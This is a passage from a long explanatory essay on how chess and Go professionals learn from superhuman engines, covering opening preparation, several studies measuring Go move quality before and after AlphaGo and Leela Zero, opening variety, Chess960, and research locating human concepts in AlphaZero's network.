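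Delo gives no source for this, and its conclusion may overstate how blindly players trusted the engine. A grandmaster doesn't need to know how AlphaZero's network works to see why an enemy pawn next to the king is dangerous. Players may well have found the idea in AlphaZero's games and then understood it in ordinary chess terms. This seems easier with a pawn attack than with a quiet opening move in Go, because the threatened king is visible on the board.

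Carlsen spoke more generally in a 2026 interview with the Spanish newspaper AS, which 24h's *Carlsen* (2026) reports in Vietnamese. He said people had discovered that humans are not that good at chess and still have a lot to learn, and that the same technology makes it increasingly hard to gain an advantage over an opponent.

### Building an opening with an engine

Chess players use engines most heavily to prepare openings, working out lines before a game and then playing them from memory. A player chooses an opening, looks at the engine's best few moves in the first important position and picks one. The player then consults the engine about each of the opponent's likely replies, and continues until reaching positions they are happy to handle alone.

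Engine lines are hard to memorize because there are so many. If the opponent has three sensible replies on each of eight moves, a player has 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, lines to remember. Players can reduce the number by concentrating on what a particular opponent tends to play and by choosing moves that leave few good replies. Jacobs writes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following engine-checked lines that both sides know lead to equality.

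Because everyone can use the same engines, an engine's first choice is often the move the opponent has prepared for most thoroughly. Jacobs reports that younger grandmasters therefore sometimes choose second-best moves on purpose. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges for the world title, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez opening with a move that engines had long rated inferior. The commentator Peter Leko, a former challenger for the title, said he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to work out his replies during the game, and he lost.

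A player with this approach uses the engine mainly to see how much a surprise move weakens their position. A small loss in evaluation may be worth accepting if the move takes the opponent beyond their preparation. The engine's evaluation doesn't include what the opponent has memorised, so the player has to judge that.

Carlsen told AS that when he was playing for world championships, he studied specific lines deeply to use against one opponent, and that he now concentrates on more general ideas.

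### Playing a move to see it refuted

To refute a move is to show, by playing the right replies, that it is bad. A player with an engine can do this to a favourite move at any time, and it is probably the most direct way to turn a verdict into a reason. Players tend to describe parts of the method rather than a fixed routine. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

1. Choose a move before looking at the engine, ideally in a real game, and remember why it seemed good.
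2. Compare it with the engine's choice. If the estimates are almost equal, there may be nothing to explain.
3. If the chosen move is clearly worse, play it against the engine and try to make it work.
4. Go back and try other continuations, until it is clear which reply causes the trouble.
5. Play the engine's move, and try the replies that seem to punish it.
6. Change one detail of the position and check whether the engine's preference changes.
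7. State the reason, and use it to predict the engine's choice in a new position.

A beginner's mistake in chess shows how this can work. White's knight is attacking Black's pawn on e5 (column e, row 5). The engine recommends defending the pawn with a knight, but the student, playing Black, defends it by moving another pawn to f6. The engine takes the e5 pawn anyway. If the student recaptures with the f-pawn, White's queen moves to h5 and gives check. If the student blocks with the g-pawn, the queen captures on e5, again with check, and then takes the rook in the corner. Moving the king instead exposes it to attack.

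The student now knows that White's capture worked because moving the f-pawn opened the diagonal from h5 to the king. From this, the student can predict that the same capture will fail if Black defends with a pawn on d6, which keeps the diagonal closed. It does fail, because White loses a knight for a pawn.

Quiet moves in Go are much harder to learn from this way. The player in the first section wanted to open in the centre at K10, which was estimated to lower Black's chance of winning by almost ten percentage points. That player can try K10 against KataGo a dozen times and lose every time, yet no single reply looks like the punishment. Black's position gradually gets worse. KataGo is so much stronger that the player would also have lost after the best move, so the defeats teach the player very little beyond the estimate.

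Professionals can learn from such defeats if they look for a pattern. The Korea Times says Shin studied KataGo for months before their match. He told Seoul Shinmun that in practice he tried meeting its attacks head-on, and sometimes lost his lead early. Even when he compromised successfully, KataGo could suddenly close much of the gap. He concluded that he should play defensively and exploit the fact that KataGo only plays blue spots. He said the plan worked in the third game, but that it was hard to call it a success in the second.

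Morse describes a limit to what even Shin can learn by playing through variations. He thinks Shin could calculate sequences at least as well as KataGo in that match, though this is one teacher's opinion and a surprising one. Morse says Shin had trouble judging the positions at the end of those sequences. One line might leave him ahead by nine points and another by seven, but he would not know those numbers, and the two positions would look completely different. KataGo is far better at judging which is better.

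Reviewing a game with an engine can also make players think they have learned more than they have. In the comments on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay mainly about amateurs, one reader suggested playing a whole game without help and then comparing each move with the engine's. Another warned that a move may seem obvious once the engine has shown it, even if the player would never have found it. This is a good reason for players to choose a move before seeing the engine's, and to test their explanation on a new position afterwards.

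Top professionals don't claim to understand everything they study. Matovic's *Article* (2026), a forum thread with excerpts from the MIT Technology Review article, quotes a leading player named Kim, who says that learning from AI depends less on reasoning through each move than on developing "a gut feeling". Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says top players have not yet been able to deduce the general principles behind the engines' moves. According to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, Lee Sedol said in September 2026 that understanding about three out of ten AI moves is enough to be a top-ranked player. This was a rough estimate he gave at a conference seven years after retiring, and nobody has measured the actual figure. He also thought that players' understanding had risen a lot over years of study, and that this was why they had begun to play in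 a human way again.

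## Did professional play get better, and did it become more uniform?

Lee Sedol's estimate of three in ten was a guess about how much players understand. Researchers have measured how highly an engine rates the moves professionals play, which is easier. By that standard, professional Go improved soon after AlphaGo, at least in the opening, where players can rely most on memory. Whether openings also became more alike depends a good deal on what researchers count.

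### Seventy years of openings

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. (The first author is Minkyu Shin, a marketing researcher, not the player Shin Jin-seo.) They had KataGo choose its own move in each position, using 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision. They then compared the two moves in a Decision Quality Index:

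$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (\text{win rate after the engine's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move})$$

Both win rates are KataGo's estimates, in per cent. A player who chooses the engine's move scores 100. In the invented display from the first section, F17 would score 99.3 and K10, the move in the centre, would score 90.4.

The researchers estimated the quality of play in each year while holding the players constant, so that a change in who was playing could not by itself produce a trend. Quality barely moved from 1950 to 2016, then rose. *AI makes humans better*, Knotwilg's translation of a Belgian press report for a Go forum, puts the yearly figure between −0.2 and 0.2 until 2015 and at about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021.

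The researchers were surprised that professionals' openings hardly improved over 66 years by KataGo's standard, even though players had books, study groups and eventually databases and online play. The first ten moves did improve slightly in the 1980s, but then got worse again. The researchers suggest that players may have found better openings without recognizing their value, and then dropped them.

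All of this concerns only the first 60 of the roughly 240 moves in a full game. The researchers stopped there because an earlier study by some of them had found that players learned from engines mainly in that part of the game.

### How much did new moves matter?

The study's title attributes the improvement to novelty. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database, then subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differed at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differed at move 20 scores 40.

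This score fell at first, as expected, since a growing database contains more and more sequences. It jumped after 2016 and 2017 because players were departing from known sequences earlier in the game.

The researchers then asked whether the new moves were good ones. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how the index varies with several factors at once. Leaving out its adjustments for the player and the move number, it is

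$$\text{DQI} = 0.598\,A - 0.608\,N + 0.515\,(A \times N)$$

where *A* is 1 for moves after the arrival of superhuman engines and 0 before, and *N* is 1 for the novel move in a game and 0 for all its other moves. Filling in the four combinations gives these scores, relative to an ordinary move before AI:

| | Before AI | After AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
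| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |
| Gap | −0.608 | −0.093 | 0.515 |

Before AI, professionals' novel moves scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than their other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contributed more to decision quality than known ones, when in fact they had improved more but were still slightly worse.

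Novelty also explains very little of the overall rise. A game has only one novel move by this definition, so about one move in 60 received the extra 0.515 points. Averaged over all 60 moves, that is less than 0.01 points, while the other moves improved by roughly 0.6. A willingness to experiment may still have helped players in some broader way, as the researchers suggest, but the regression can't show it. They leave it to future work to establish whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

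Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to about 18 percentage points of estimated win rate by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved. That is worth little more than one point of territory, judging by figures in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a competitive Go player who disputes the study's conclusions. On the author's home computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board goes from 44 to 60 per cent if the komi rises from 6.5 points to 7.5. An engine can very reliably win with a one-point lead, but two humans with 180 moves still to play will make many mistakes bigger than that.

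### Did players just memorise?

Players could have raised their scores by memorising engine moves without learning anything else. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways, and the improvement still appeared in every test. The essay's author finds none of the tests convincing. Most of the objections are good, because the tests check for a kind of memorising that Go players seldom do.

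About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice. In one test the researchers excluded these and found that the quality of the remaining 60 per cent, which players could not have got by copying that choice, still rose sharply. But players also learn moves other than the first choice. According to the essay, in the early part of a game there are almost always more than ten moves that engines and humans rate about equally, and strong players have a fair idea of which they are. Someone who used to play K10 and has since memorised F17 as an acceptable alternative to C17 gains almost nine points on the index without matching the engine. A move memorised from Leela Zero would also fall in the 60 per cent wherever KataGo's first choice was different.

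Another test looked at moves 21 to 50, and their quality had risen as well. By move 21, 99 per cent of games differ from every earlier game, so the researchers reasoned that nobody could have memorised the best move from there on. This reasoning would work much better for chess, where players memorise positions of the entire board, than for Go, where they memorise joseki one corner at a time and the corners have little effect on each other early in the game. The essay describes a practice game that had reached move 36. Its position had not matched any in a database of 80,000 games since move 7, yet the players knew every move by heart within its own corner. The author estimates making only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game. Shin Jin-seo's 50 memorised moves against KataGo are very consistent with this account.

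The researchers also looked at players' replies immediately after an opponent departed from the engine's line. For example, if the first two moves of a game match KataGo's choices and Black's next move does not, White's reply lies outside the sequence that both might have memorised. These replies improved too, but Black may have chosen the engine's second-best move, and White may have memorised the answer to that as well. If Black's move was a real mistake, White may have memorised how to punish it after trying it out against an engine. A player who learns a refutation this way is still remembering it, but probably understands it better than a bare sequence, having seen what the bad move allows.

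The other two tests concern novelty. Novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice also began to come earlier in the game, but the same objection about second choices applies. For the final test, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, dated just before superhuman engines arrived. If players had been copying engine games, many of their new moves should have stopped counting as new, but the trend hardly changed. However, at 60 moves a game, the added moves make only 10,000 games. Go games diverge so quickly that this sample would have contained few of the exact sequences a professional had looked at in private. The test could easily have missed a great deal of copying.

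The study therefore makes it very unlikely that players only memorised engine games from the first move onwards. They could still have memorised better corner patterns (joseki), along with the main alternatives and refutations. The researchers claim only that memorising can't be the whole explanation. That is plausible, because a player still has to choose which joseki to start, and KataGo evaluates that choice by the whole board. Someone who picked among memorised joseki at random would surely lose points, but it is unclear how many. Without that figure, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better patterns and how much from better choices.

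A forum user called jeromie, replying to Knotwilg, suggested a third possibility. A player who can check ideas with an engine afterwards will try more of them in practice and keep the ones the engine approves. Playing these moves would be neither copying nor quite independent judgement, because the player would have thought of them and the engine would have confirmed them. This would explain why novel moves came earlier and gave up less.

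### After move 60

The best evidence that professionals memorise engine moves is that their play showed no measured improvement after move 60. If they had learned how an engine judges positions, they should judge better in the middle of the game, where most games are decided. The essay's author had expected at least a little progress there, and concludes that professionals copy patterns without understanding them well enough to use them later.

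That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, partly because the index becomes less sensitive as a game goes on. When one side already has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a mistake that costs three points may hardly change the estimate, and an improvement that saves three points will not show up either. The essay itself makes the point about mistakes, to explain why the index exaggerates early ones.

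Professionals may also have been playing harder positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that since 2016 professionals have kept more fights and contested areas unresolved at the same time. In balanced positions, human error rates rise through the late middlegame as these fights accumulate. A player who makes as many mistakes as before in harder positions has improved. Nobody seems to have adjusted the quality scores for difficulty, so this improvement is only a possibility, but it makes the lack of measured progress less discouraging.

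### Who gained most

A second study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023; published in the Strategic Management Journal in 2025), compared 749,190 professional moves from before and after the public release of a superhuman engine with the engine's own choices. Players made fewer and smaller errors after the release. The gains were largest early in the game, which agrees with the other study.

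Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that move quality was fairly stable until 2017, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two percentage points higher in less than two years. This gain is around three times the 0.6 in the regression above, but the two studies used different moves and engines, so little can be read into the difference.

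Younger players improved more than older ones, and players in countries with more exposure to AI improved more than players elsewhere. These differences are better evidence than the timing alone that engines caused the improvement, because any other change in professional Go in 2017 would need to have favoured the same players to explain them. Korean players who had no access to engines during military service did not improve significantly, which fits the pattern.

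Treacy (2025), in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, a press release from the University at Albany, reports that the researchers put the age difference down to digital literacy. Young players may simply have had fewer habits to give up and more hours to spend. (The release also wrongly credits Google with the engine, Leela.)

Engines improved the move quality of less skilled professionals more than that of the best ones. In a later paper by the same group, *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked instead at the creation of new knowledge, and found that AI helped highly skilled players more. They argue that because an engine doesn't explain its moves, only top professionals know enough to learn from it. The two findings are compatible because a weaker professional has more room to improve and can close much of the gap in move quality by memorising a pattern, while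 working out which new patterns are worth playing takes more skill.

### The chess comparison

Chess is the best comparison because its professionals had strong engines long before AlphaZero. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to evaluate 11.6 million moves from tournament games played between 1985 and 2021. They followed each year's 20 highest-rated players overall, the top 20 under age 20, and the top 20 over 65. These players made half of the moves, and their opponents made the rest.

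The best players mostly improved gradually from the mid-1990s until the early 2010s. The researchers had expected two periods of rapid progress, one in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet reached players' homes, and another after neural engines arrived in the late 2010s. Only the juniors clearly made a sudden jump, around 1999. The seniors seem to have made one in the mid-2010s, but this may be because earlier data on them was sparse. No group made a sudden jump after the neural engines arrived.

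The accuracy of the top 20 players in each year had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine available that year, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is weaker evidence than it seems that engines made players better, because both improved over those decades and any two things that rise together will be correlated. The jump among juniors is stronger evidence, because they were still learning the game when the new tools appeared, while older players had already learned it without them.

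Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said he had become a very different player. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss. Yet the quality of his moves in 2018 and 2019, though among his best, was slightly lower than in the early 2010s. AlphaZero may have changed his style without making his moves more accurate. The new style may also have given his opponents problems they handled badly, which would improve his results without raising the measured quality of his own moves.

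The obvious explanation for the difference from Go is that chess players had less left to learn. By the mid-2000s, ordinary chess engines had overtaken the best humans. Go players had nothing comparable before AlphaGo, but within about two years of it they had a superhuman engine at home.

The studies also covered nearly opposite parts of the game. The chess researchers left out the first ten moves because top players know them so well, while the Go researchers kept only the opening. If chess players took mainly openings from the neural engines, the chess study would have missed much of that influence. The Go researchers might also have reported no jump if they had left out the opening. The contrast between the two games may therefore be smaller than it appears.

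### An engine as judge

Every study so far uses an engine to judge moves, and an engine always rates its own choices highest. When KataGo is wrong, a player who copies its mistake gets a perfect score and one who avoids it gets a lower score. The measured improvement might therefore show only that players' moves have become more like the engine's. The problem is worse for Choi and colleagues, who judged moves with the same engine whose release they were studying.

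*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* accepts the Decision Quality Index as broadly sound and reports that it can distinguish humans from engines, and honest experts from those cheating with an engine. A measure of nothing but resemblance to engine play would also pass both checks, so they don't settle whether the index measures the quality of decisions.

A better defence of the index starts with games played before there was an engine to copy. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of human games from the past 300 years, in which players' moves increasingly matched those of an engine like AlphaGo Zero. Such an engine learns without human games, and players in the 18th and 19th centuries had never seen one, so they must have reached those moves because the moves worked. Agreement with the engine was therefore a sign of skill, at least until 2017,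 when it rose steeply and copying became possible. Copied moves are presumably about as good as the same moves found independently.

Game results also give the index some support. Treacy quotes the researchers as finding that better move quality eventually leads to winning the game. This evidence isn't circular, because who wins doesn't depend on the engine's evaluations. But the release gives no figure for the size of the effect, and a link between good moves and winning doesn't show how much the whole profession has improved.

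Game results can't show whether professional play improved overall, because if every professional improves equally, each wins as many games as before. Ratings have the same limitation, since they measure players against each other. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, a study of professional shogi, used results rather than engine evaluations. It found that AI had narrowed the differences in innate ability between players of the same age, which agrees with the finding that weaker Go professionals gained most. But it can't show how much the general level of play rose, if it rose at all.

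Researchers could measure the general level of professional play without relying on an engine's evaluations by comparing how many handicap stones professionals from different years needed against the same engine. If the players of 2015 had needed three stones and today's needed two, that would prove they had improved. Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match against KataGo provides a recent result, but there is no 2015 result to compare it with because KataGo did not exist then.

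Professionals probably play better openings now, because the moves they adopt from a superhuman engine are usually improvements. The effect on human games is probably small, since the gain is only a point or so of territory before the hardest part of the game, and most opponents have gained as much.

### New games from fewer patterns

Players may now leave known paths earlier, but other research suggests that their games have become less varied. Choi and colleagues (2025) studied standard patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves of a sequence, in nearly 70,000 professional games by more than 1,700 players. After superhuman engines became available, professionals changed which patterns they used, and the variety of their moves fell. An earlier summary of the project, MIT FutureTech's *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* (2023), reports that players also significantly changed their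 first move and their first invasion in each quarter of the board.

These findings are compatible with a rise in novelty. If players know ten good patterns for each corner, they can combine the four corners in 10,000 ways. If engines cut the list to five, 625 combinations remain, and players can still interleave the moves of different corners in a vast number of orders. Almost every game would be new by move 20, although each corner had become more predictable. The novelty score counts new arrangements, whereas spectators who complain that games look the same are probably noticing the repeated corner patterns.

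Some of the novelty was also bound to be temporary. When professionals all switch to new moves, their games differ from everything in the database, even if the new games closely resemble each other. Knotwilg described following the engines as "not a change in behavior, only a change of source".

The most useful long view comes from Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, who studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He looked mainly at the first two moves, one by each player, because they largely determine the type of opening. To measure variety he used the effective number of openings,

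$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of games that begin with opening *i*. If players use four openings equally often, the effective number is 4. If they play one of the four in 97 per cent of games and each of the others in 1 per cent, it is about 1.2. Over the whole period players used 256 openings, but so unequally that the effective number is only about 11.

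By this measure, variety had been falling well before AlphaGo. It reached a low in 1996 and its lowest point in 2012, then rose moderately as superhuman engines arrived. Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from year to year. This rate of change spiked sharply in 2018, then returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared. The upheaval was far bigger in the 1930s, when young Japanese professionals experimented with radically new openings.

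This does not really contradict the loss of variety that Choi and colleagues found. Two moves are a small part of a game, and players can begin in slightly more ways while continuing in fewer. Beheim found an example in a popular opening where each player takes a 4-4 point, in neighbouring corners. The number of common continuations up to the seventh move grew enormously after the internet arrived and shrank again after AI.

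Engines evidently did not start the decline in variety. Beheim connects it to the way professionals are organised. Openings were most varied when players formed many small communities and least varied when they formed a few large ones, where good ideas and criticism of moves reached everyone quickly. Criticism from a human could be enough. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a particular eighth move that had been growing in popularity and winning a respectable share of games, and it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. Engines evaluate moves constantly, and every professional can see the same evaluation on the same evening.

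The general style of play could also become more uniform, not just the openings. Cerioli and colleagues studied style by measuring what they call strategic tension, which is high when the outcome in one part of the board depends heavily on other parts. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added stones at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas were affected together. They treated these dependencies as a network and took its largest eigenvalue, a number that grows when many strong links connect the same parts. Then they added up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

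Tension in professional games was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a level higher than before the rise and closer to that of engines. General improvement probably doesn't explain the rise, since tension goes down as amateurs get stronger. The researchers conclude that professionals learned a more engine-like style.

AlphaGo may well have contributed to the peak, but the rise that began in 2008 is harder to attribute to engines. The researchers point to programs such as Crazy Stone, but these were much weaker than professionals. Bilalić and colleagues cite ratings of about 2000 for Crazy Stone and almost 4000 for the best human, so a champion probably had little to copy from the program. The internet, or changing fashions among human players, seems a more natural explanation for those years. Professionals also did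 not copy everything about the engines. Compared with the years before 2016, they now play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, while the mixed group of tournament engines in the study did the opposite.

### Shuffling the pieces

In chess, a more drastic remedy for memorised openings is to change the starting position. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, the same for both sides. It is now known as Chess960, Fischer Random or freestyle chess. Fischer disliked memorised openings before engines had surpassed the best humans, but engine preparation has renewed interest in his idea. The first official world championship was held in 2019, when Wesley So beat Carlsen in the final, and in 2025 the format was adopted by a new international tour that Carlsen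 had helped to found.

The name Chess960 comes from the number of starting positions. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possibilities. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and the two knights can go on the remaining five squares in ten ways. The king must stand between the rooks, so the last three pieces can be placed in only one way. That makes 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions.

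With 960 starting positions, the 6,561 lines in the previous section's example of opening preparation would become about 6.3 million. The organisers draw the position shortly before play, so players have no time to prepare properly and must start thinking on the first move.

This takes away the memorised sequence, but players can still use general ideas they learned from engines, such as the value of a far-advanced rook pawn. So far the format is better evidence that leading players are tired of opening preparation than that ordinary chess has become uniform. Players also give up centuries of shared knowledge about the usual position along with the engine lines. Go players have less need of such a remedy because, although they may know every corner by heart, within about 20 moves they almost always reach a whole-board position that no professional has seen before.

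## Does seeing an engine's reasons teach more than seeing its moves?

A player who reaches a position that no professional has seen before can't repeat an engine's move from memory, but knowing why similar moves work can help. Players might learn these reasons faster if an engine showed them more than its moves, and the history of Go provides a rough test. From March 2016, professionals could see the moves AlphaGo played. From October 2017, when volunteers released Leela Zero, they could also see which alternatives an engine had examined, its estimated win rate for each, and the continuation it predicted.

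### Before and after Leela Zero

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared professional play before and after both dates. (Minkyu Shin, the first author, also led the study of seventy years of openings.) They took 1.36 million moves from games between Korean professionals, 357 players in all, from January 2014 to March 2020. They had Leela Zero choose its own move in every position, and then calculated the Human-AI Gap for each human move:

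$$\text{Human-AI Gap} = \text{win rate after the engine's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move}$$

Both win rates are Leela Zero's estimates, in per cent. The Decision Quality Index from the previous section is 100 minus a gap of this kind.

In the invented display from the first section, the gap for K10 is 47.8 − 38.2 = 9.6 percentage points. The gap is 0.7 for F17 and zero for C17, the engine's choice. A player who met three such positions and chose each move once would have an average gap of 3.4 points, close to the professionals' average of 3.52. The professionals' median gap was only 1.68. As in the example, a minority of moves with large gaps pulled the average up.

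The gap barely shrank in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but shrank markedly after Leela Zero came out. Nearly all of the improvement was in each player's first 50 moves. From the 51st move to the 140th, professionals did no better after Leela Zero than they had before AlphaGo.

The first 50 moves by each player take a game to about move 100, much later than move 60, after which there was no progress according to the essay disputing the seventy-year study. Players can't memorise whole positions that late, and by then the corners have usually begun to affect each other. So professionals may have learned something more general than corner patterns, though not enough to help them in the fights that follow.

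They also had most to learn in those fights, since their play fell furthest short of the engine's between each player's 31st and 60th moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the study, suggests a reason. At the start the stones hardly interact, so a professional can play almost as well as an engine. Good moves become much harder to find once the two sides clash. Towards the end there are fewer moves to choose from, and the gap narrows again.

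Engines tend to score their own moves higher, which could have distorted the timing. A player who copied AlphaGo lost points wherever Leela Zero would have chosen a different move, so AlphaGo's moves would look less instructive than they were. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because home engines also gave high scores to AlphaGo's best-known novelties, such as the early 3-3 invasion.

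As a check on the measure, the 2020 version compares winners' moves, which had an average gap of 3.43 points, with losers' moves, which averaged 3.88. This gives the measure only limited support, because a loser's gaps are almost bound to be larger. The engine's estimate of the loser's chance of winning has to fall from about 50 per cent to zero by the end of the game, and it falls when the loser chooses moves with large gaps. The comparison covers roughly 75 moves by each player, so a difference of 0.45 points per move adds up to about 34 points, enough to bring the loser down from 50 per cent to 16. The check does show that by about move 150 Leela Zero's estimates usually favoured the player who went on to win.

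### Players in the army

Many things changed in professional Go after October 2017, so the timing alone doesn't show that Leela Zero caused the improvement. South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, which provided a comparison group. Players in the army had little free time and no powerful computer, and they could play in a tournament at most once a month. Shin and colleagues compared players whom the army had cut off from engines for at least six months with players who were not serving. They allowed for differences in skill by measuring each player's changes against that player's own average.

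Players with access to engines had significantly smaller gaps in most months after Leela Zero's release. The serving players' gap stayed roughly flat for the whole period, changing significantly in only one month, April 2018.

The 2020 version measures the contrast by subtracting the change among players without engine access from the change among players with it. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. After Leela Zero's release, access to engines reduced the gap by an estimated 0.278 points per move, or nearly 14 points of estimated win rate over 50 moves.

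The same paper describes a 13-year-old professional who secretly used an engine during an online tournament match in September 2020 and confessed two months later. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her 51 other matches. Using an engine during play thus improved her moves by about 1.3 points on average, nearly five times what professionals gained from studying with one.

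Army service might have harmed players' Go even without engines, since serving players missed tournaments and group study. To test this, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before anyone had a superhuman engine, and found that service made no significant difference to their gap. This is a sensible check, but players who served in 2015 weren't missing much that was new. Those who served after 2017 missed both the engines and what their colleagues were telling each other about them.

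Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the engine's reasoning and not from its moves. Part of their evidence is that between AlphaGo and Leela Zero, the estimated benefit for players outside the army was 0.076 points, which is not significantly different from zero. But the standard error is 0.133, so the 95 per cent range runs from a loss of about 0.19 points to a benefit of about 0.34, and it includes the later benefit of 0.278. The army comparison therefore can't show that players learned less from AlphaGo's moves than from Leela Zero's display.

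Comparing soldiers with other players also can't show whether people learned from AlphaGo's games before Leela Zero was available. Nobody outside DeepMind had AlphaGo at home, and soldiers could presumably still see its games in a newspaper. If both groups had learned equally from those games, the estimated difference between them would be zero. The better evidence is that players outside the army hardly improved until they had Leela Zero.

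### Is a continuation a reason?

Most players looked at Leela Zero's analysis through a program such as Lizzie, which draws coloured circles on the engine's candidate moves, with an estimated win rate in each, and shows the expected continuation. It also graphs the win rate over the whole game.

Shin and colleagues call this access to the engine's "reasoning processes", a generous term, since in a quiet opening position the continuation only leads to another evaluation that needs explaining.

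Even so, players can learn more from Lizzie than from a game record. Suppose an engine recommends a move that seems to fail because the opponent can cut it off from its neighbours. In the game record, the opponent doesn't cut, and the reader has to guess why. With Lizzie, the player can make the cut and watch the engine capture the cutting stone with the help of a nearby black stone. The player can then remove that black stone and see whether the engine still recommends the move. If it doesn't, the player has found a reason for the move that also applies to other positions. But the engine provides only moves and numbers, so the player has to think of the questions and put the answers together.

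A beginner may not notice the cut, or may not know which stone to remove. This fits Choi and colleagues' argument that only top professionals know enough to learn from an engine's unexplained moves.

### Or simply more practice?

Leela Zero also gave players far more to study than AlphaGo's published games had. They could run it at home and get a superhuman evaluation of every move in every game they played.

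The improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with the engine's reasons. Players may have used the graph to find where their win rate had dropped, learned the better move, and gone on to the next mistake. Or they may have looked at so many engine moves that good ones began to look natural. A leading player named Kim told MIT Technology Review about developing "a gut feeling," which seems to be something like this.

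Relying on reasons may even have held professionals back. Rules about influence and territory simplify Go enough for a human to play it, but every simplification fails in some positions, as the proverb about the second line did. A player who has absorbed thousands of an engine's moves may judge a position better than one who still starts from the rules, even without a better rule to offer.

This explanation fits the data about as well as that of Shin and colleagues. It fits amateurs better, since many of them probably look mainly at where the graph drops, but it fits Shin Jin-seo worse, because he rearranges stones to find out why the engine recommends the move it marks in blue. The two explanations overlap, though. A player who plays the cut and sees it fail has found a reason, and has also gained another example that may contribute to what later feels like intuition.

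An experiment could separate the two. Two groups of strong players would get the same positions and the same number of hours. One group would see only the engine's moves, while the other would also see its estimates and continuations and could try out moves. Both groups would then play new positions without help. Nobody seems to have done this with professionals. Until someone does, the safest reading of the Korean study is that professionals learned much more from having an engine than from reading AlphaGo's games, though we can't tell why from the study.

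### Looking for reasons inside AlphaZero

Lizzie can show only what an engine's search found. The evaluations come from a neural network, so some researchers have looked there for the engine's reasons. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games.

The network may still evaluate positions differently from humans. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level and processes each position in successive layers. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's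 strength.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used and humans did not, without knowing in advance what those ideas were, and then teach them to people. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the peer-reviewed version of the work with four grandmasters mentioned in the first section.

They started by assuming that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network. Each layer turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

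To find a direction, the researchers took a position and ran AlphaZero's search. They compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it examined and rejected. If a concept was the reason for the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. They therefore looked for the simplest direction *v* that satisfied

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

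where *z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>* is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>* the list after *t* moves of the rejected one. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the entries of *v*, ignoring minus signs, which pushes most of them to zero. (A direction made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the method needs some way to exclude it.)

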